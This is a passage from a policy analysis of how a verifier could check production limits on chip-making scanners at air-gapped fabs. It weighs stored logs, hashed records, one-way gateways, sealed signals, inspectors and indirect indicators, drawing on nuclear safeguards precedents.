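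The rule would not detect a moved scanner. It would keep counting the machine against the old fab, which a party determined to build a secret plant might accept. To catch the move, the verifier would still need to visit promptly after a long silence. Fishing authorities can send an aircraft to look for a missing vessel, and seismic waves from a secret nuclear test cross borders, but nobody can see a scanner from outside a guarded building.

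Counting silence as use would also be hard on fabs with air gaps. A scanner that never reported would be counted as making 108,000 passes a month, or 5,400 wafers, and would exceed its limit on paper even if it stood idle. A fab could still choose isolation, but it would have to let someone read the log regularly or run fewer scanners.

The hardest case is a gap in the data that the fab did not cause. A power-plant operator is responsible for its own analyser, but a scanner's data may pass through ASML, and a new export control could stop ASML from receiving it. Charging a Chinese fab for a US decision would give China a good reason to reject the whole system. CTBTO's treatment of its communications contractor suggests a fairer approach, since it also calculates the contractor's availability excluding sites that lost power or were under maintenance. A verifier could waive the charge when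 the vendor or a foreign government had cut the link, provided the fab kept sending its data by another route or stored it under seal until an inspector could read it.

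## Checking scanners that have no live connection

Some fabs may never accept a live connection that an outsider could use to reach their scanners. A verifier could still check those machines, but it would learn less, learn it later or need more inspectors. Nuclear inspectors have been relying more on remote data because it saves effort and money, according to Smartt's *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards*.

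The table lists the main options. The delays are rough estimates, because nobody appears to have tried these methods on scanners to verify an agreement.

| Option | What someone installs | What leaves the fab | How late the verifier learns | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored records | Storage for the scanner's log | A count of passes, or only the inspectors' findings | Up to 90 days, with quarterly visits | The fab loses or overwrites the log |
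| One-way gateway | A transmitter inside and a receiver outside | Data the fab approves | Minutes to a day | A lost file can't be requested again |
| Bare periodic signal | A sealed device on the scanner | The machine's identity and the time | One reporting interval | Someone moves the device to another place |
| Resident inspectors | An office and access rules | Inspectors' findings | About a day | The fab limits where they can go |
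| Short-notice inspectors | Nothing permanent | Inspectors' findings | Until the next visit | The fab delays their entry |
| Remote video | A camera and a temporary connection | Pictures of the machine | Until the next call | The fab stages or fakes the video |
| Indirect signs | Power meters, reports from suppliers | Power readings, orders | Weeks to months | The signs have innocent explanations |

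### Reading stored records at visits

The simplest substitute for a live connection is to leave the scanner's log in the fab and read it during visits. The IAEA's cameras and radiation detectors already either send data to the agency in real time or store it for inspectors to review on site, according to the agency's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*.

Suppose a fab sends the verifier a daily count of passes made by the scanner in the earlier illustration, and inspectors visit every 90 days. The link fails after day 30 and returns after day 60. If the scanner's log survives, the fab can send the missing counts on day 61, and the verifier gets the count for day 31 a month late. If the fab doesn't send them, inspectors can read the log on day 90. Either way, the verifier ends up with a count for every day. If the fab ran the scanner nonstop during the failure, the log would show 108,000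 passes over those 30 days, when the limit allowed 60,000.

The delay still matters, because the extra 48,000 passes are enough for 2,400 finished wafers, and the fab might have shipped the chips before anyone read the log.

If the fab kept no records, the inspectors on day 90 would find the scanner in place and working normally. They would not know whether it had made 0 or 108,000 passes in the missing month, and later visits would not narrow that range. The verifier could only assume the worst case, as US regulators do with power plants.

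A running total would recover most of the information lost when a scanner's connection fails. If the scanner had made 5,000,000 passes in its lifetime when the link failed and 5,060,000 when it returned, it made 60,000 in between, though the verifier couldn't tell on which days. An agreement should at least require a total that survives a network failure. A full log would be better, and the fab should keep it for longer than the interval between visits. With 180 days of storage, no data would be lost if one visit were cancelled. GEM's message storage would be far too small, since it may hold only one carrier's worth of messages.

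A similar case to the worked example occurred at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in 2022, after Russian forces took control of it. Data from the plant stopped reaching the IAEA on 30 May and resumed on 12 June. The agency's cameras had kept recording, so it could download the images from those 13 days and check that nothing was missing, Modern Power Systems reported. Grossi welcomed the restored link but said inspectors still had to visit for checks that can't be done remotely. The cameras belonged to the IAEA, whereas the fab holds a scanner's log and could falsify it before inspectors arrive.

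### A design that keeps the data on site

A verifier can make it much harder for a fab to rewrite its log later, without ever taking a copy. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to do this for AI data centres. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its design, confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form:

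1. Small devices on the network cables copy the traffic entering and leaving the AI servers, and calculate hashes of it. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the data.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the data centre's owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The owner must feed the matching data into an isolated group of computers on the site.
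4. At least three computers check the data against the hashes and rerun the AI computation. The owner trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last.
5. If the computers agree, they release a result in a form that both sides approved beforehand.

An owner who has deleted or altered the data fails the challenge. To prevent tampering, Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of who enters the building and which devices they touch, in addition to seals or special chips. The draft leaves open how to tell cheating from a technical fault.

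Parts of this would be easier in a fab. The log is small, and one hash could cover a whole day. A common type of hash is 64 characters long, so staff at an air-gapped fab could read it to the verifier over the telephone. The fab would need to add a long random number to the log before hashing it. Otherwise, if the log held little more than a pass count, the verifier could hash every possible count until one matched.

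The on-site computers would also have less to do. They would add up the passes in the log and report whether the total was within the limit, without revealing the recipes or the number of exposures per layer. A nuclear inspection system called CIVET worked in a similar way, analysing radiation data from warheads and giving inspectors only a go or no-go result. Cankaya suggests that the on-site computers might be replaced with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such proofs still take a lot of computation for AI models but should take far less for a sum.

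The check itself would change most, because inspectors can rerun an AI computation and compare the outputs, but they cannot rerun the exposure of a wafer. If the fab left a third of its passes out of the log before hashing it, the hash would still match the log. The fab would therefore also have to hash the records of its etching machines, wafer purchases and shipments on the same day. It could still lie, but it would have to make all the records consistent before it knew which ones the inspectors would ask for.

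Cankaya's formula for random checks shows how few of these comparisons the inspectors would need. If a fraction p of the records is false, n checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the fab left 10% of its wafer carriers out of the scanner's log. Inspectors could pick carriers at random from the etching records and look for each one in the log. With 29 picks, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one carrier that the log omitted, however many carriers the fab had processed.

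The verifier would also have to collect the data somewhere other than the network. Cankaya's devices can sit on network cables because an AI server's output leaves through them, but a scanner's output is wafers, and the operator can keep printing with the machine offline. A fab version would need a counter at the scanner, such as a sensor that registers each carrier as it arrives, and inspectors would have to check that no wafers could reach the machine by another route.

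### Letting data out but no commands in

A one-way gateway would suit a fab that mainly fears commands from outside. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *unidirectional gateway* as having hardware that can pass data from one network to another but is physically unable to send anything back. In a typical optical version, a laser on the fab's side sends light through a glass fibre to a detector outside. Someone who took over every computer on the outside would still have no laser to send a signal in.

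Ordinary file transfers need replies, which the fibre can't carry, so the gateway's software has to imitate them. Software on the fab's side accepts the scanner's log and confirms receipt, as ASML's server would. It then sends the contents through the fibre, and software outside the fab rebuilds the file for the vendor or verifier.

If part of a file gets lost in transit, the receiver can't ask for it again. The fab could send each file several times and number the files so that the receiver would notice if one was missing. Inspectors could then collect the missing file at their next visit.

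Nuclear plants use the same principle. In draft guidance on protecting plants' computers, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes an acceptable design with five security levels, where data can only flow outwards from the two most protected. The NRC prefers to have hardware enforce this, with a transmitter on the more secure side and a receiver on the less secure one. It also warns that a one-way device isn't enough, because attackers can get in through suppliers, portable drives, wireless links or physical access. The 2018 virus at TSMC arrived on a new machine, so a gateway wouldn't have stopped it.

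A gas power plant and the maker of its turbine are a closer parallel to a scanner and its maker. Security rules required the plant's owner to cut outside access to critical systems, including the turbine maker's access, but the service contract required that the maker receive monitoring data. The plant installed one-way devices that send the turbine's data to a remote monitoring centre, according to Owl Cyber Defense, which sells the devices.

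A fab that used a one-way gateway would give up remote repair, since ASML could read a scanner's data but not control its screen or send it a file. Engineers would have to bring updates in person. The gateway also wouldn't protect process secrets, so a fab worried about them would need to filter the data first, perhaps down to a daily count of passes. If an EUV scanner does need regular contact with ASML to keep working, the gateway would block that too.

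### A signal with no process data

A fab that refuses to send even a pass count might agree to send proof that the scanner is still there. A sealed device on the machine could transmit its serial number and the time once an hour, with a digital signature to show which device sent the message. The signal would mainly help detect a moved scanner, since it would be the same whether the fab made 3,000 wafers a month or 5,400.

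The signal would be useful for a production limit if it also showed whether the scanner was running. The scanner in the illustration makes at most 150 passes an hour, so in 400 hours it could make no more than 60,000 passes, the limit for the month. A fab could prove it had complied by running at full speed for 400 hours and leaving the machine idle for the other 320. If it ran slowly all month instead, the signal would not show whether it had stayed within the limit. The fab would have to reveal how busy its scanner was, but not how it made its chips.

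The fab might worry that the verifier's device could smuggle out secrets, for example by slightly varying when it sends each message. Cankaya proposes letting the site's owner receive each message and retransmit it at batched or random times. An optical splitter would send a copy back to the verifier's device, which could check that the owner had not altered the message.

The verifier, by contrast, worries that someone will detach the device and leave it transmitting in an empty room. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes one way to check an AI chip's location, which is to measure how long the chip takes to respond to trusted servers at known places. This wouldn't work for an isolated scanner because it can't receive queries from outside. Someone would have to visit occasionally to check that the device was still attached.

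### Inspectors and cameras

Random visits are much harder to plan around than scheduled ones. If an inspector came every 90th day, a fab could overproduce for 30 days between visits with no inspector present. If there were instead a 1 in 90 chance of a visit each day, the verifier would make the same number of visits on average but have a 28% chance of arriving during those 30 days.

Baker suggests verifying AI chips through short-notice inspections at random times. Operators would also have to keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them, so that they couldn't claim the chips inspectors asked to see had just left. Baker mentions the IAEA's "mailbox" declarations as a model for this rule. A fab could do the same with wafers, declaring each batch as it finished and holding it for a few days in case inspectors came to count. Baker's inspectors would also compare the building with its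 declared design to find secret rooms, and search declared fabs for undeclared machines.

Resident inspectors could work at the exits rather than near the scanners. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could monitor a factory's perimeter continuously and weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, as Scher and colleagues recount. Inspectors at a fab could easily spot a scanner leaving, but wafers would be harder to detect. The 2,400 extra wafers in the worked example fit in 96 carriers, which might go in a single truck. Inspectors would have to open every shipment, including small ones, and count the wafers.

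Avellar finds on-site inspections effective but expensive, and recommends them for high-risk exports of AI chips rather than routine use. Export officials already combine visits with reports. Under the Validated End-User programme, BIS vets companies, reviews their periodic reports, coordinates site visits and can withdraw its approval, according to IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. The paper proposes that private auditors do similar work under BIS's supervision. A fab might find a private auditor less threatening than a foreign official, though it would still have to decide what the auditor could see.

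In a remote video inspection, an auditor directs someone at the site to walk around with a camera. The camera doesn't need to connect to the scanner's network, so even a fab with air-gapped machines could allow the inspection. The auditor could ask to see the scanner's serial number, its running total of passes and a code chosen a moment earlier. Avellar warns that video is easier to stage than a physical visit, and that AI can now generate synthetic feeds. Unexpected requests make faking harder but not impossible. The fab would also have to trust that the auditor wasn't recording the layout of the production line.

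### Power, parts and finished chips

Electricity readings taken outside a fab can help show that it has shut down, but they reveal little about how much a working fab makes, because its air filters and cooling systems run day and night. For data centres, Baker and colleagues propose using power meters to help estimate how much computing the chips have done, then comparing that estimate with what the owner declared. The closest equivalent for a fab would be a meter on each scanner. It could show roughly when the machine was exposing wafers but not which chips it was printing, and somebody would have to install it and protect it from tampering.

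Orders for spare parts can also indicate how heavily a scanner is used. The laser in a DUV scanner wears out as it fires, so a fab that orders laser parts twice as often as expected may be printing more than it declares. It may also have had a bad batch of parts, or be stockpiling in case of new export controls. Service visits are better evidence that the machine is still there. In both cases the verifier would depend on the vendor to share its records, and might wait months to see a pattern.

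Instead of counting passes, a verifier could track sales of high-bandwidth memory, which finished AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten name SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as its only makers. If those three reported their sales, the verifier could estimate how many AI chips a foundry's customers were able to complete. This would work less well in China, where a domestic AI chip supply chain is emerging, according to Scher and colleagues.

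Finished chips can be evidence too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests having independent experts take chips apart to check that they don't exceed an agreed level of performance. This might also help check the declared passes per wafer, one of the weakest numbers in a production limit, since a cross-section of a chip shows its layers. But it can't show how many chips the fab made, and the experts could only start once they had a chip.

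Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews can reveal things that meters don't record. Baker and colleagues consider them relatively simple to introduce, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. Outside information has mattered most in finding hidden sites. By Baker's count, the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four states. It learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In the fourth state, Iraq, the UN Security Council had given it special powers. A secret fab, or hidden scanners at a declared fab, would probably be discovered in a similar way.

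### What each kind of fab might accept

A fab that wants no outside connection still has a reason to accept some check if the alternative is to stop making AI chips. Fabs isolate themselves for different reasons, so they could accept different checks.

A foundry might isolate its machines to protect its own process and its customers' designs, but still have ASML service its scanners. It could plausibly accept a daily hash of the log, with the counting done on site, because nobody outside would see a recipe. It might also send a bare signal, or a daily pass count, through a one-way gateway. If the foundry agreed, ASML could supply service records as a cross-check. Resident inspectors beside the scanners or video from the production floor would be harder to accept. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive data centres rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access,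 and a foundry would surely ask for the same.

If a Chinese fab has lost ASML's service, there would be no service visits or official parts orders to check, and a gateway that sent data to ASML would serve no purpose. Since the full log could expose any unauthorised modifications, the fab would want to keep it in China and have the on-site computers release only a total. It might also accept inspectors at the exits, who would learn little about its process.

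Beijing would presumably demand the same checks on fabs in the United States and Taiwan, as well as some control over surprise visits. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an executive council approves special "challenge" inspections by consensus. The council initially consists of the United States and China, which seems to give each a veto over visits to its own fabs. Regular visits and permanent equipment would therefore be more dependable in China than short-notice inspections.

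The verifier might still have trouble interpreting the log. ASML knows how its scanners record their work, but under a strict service ban it might need a licence to explain the format to a verifier, and Chinese engineers may have changed the software since. The verifier would then depend on the fab to explain its own records. A counter that registers wafer carriers as they reach the scanner would be cruder, but it wouldn't require help from ASML or access to the scanner's software.
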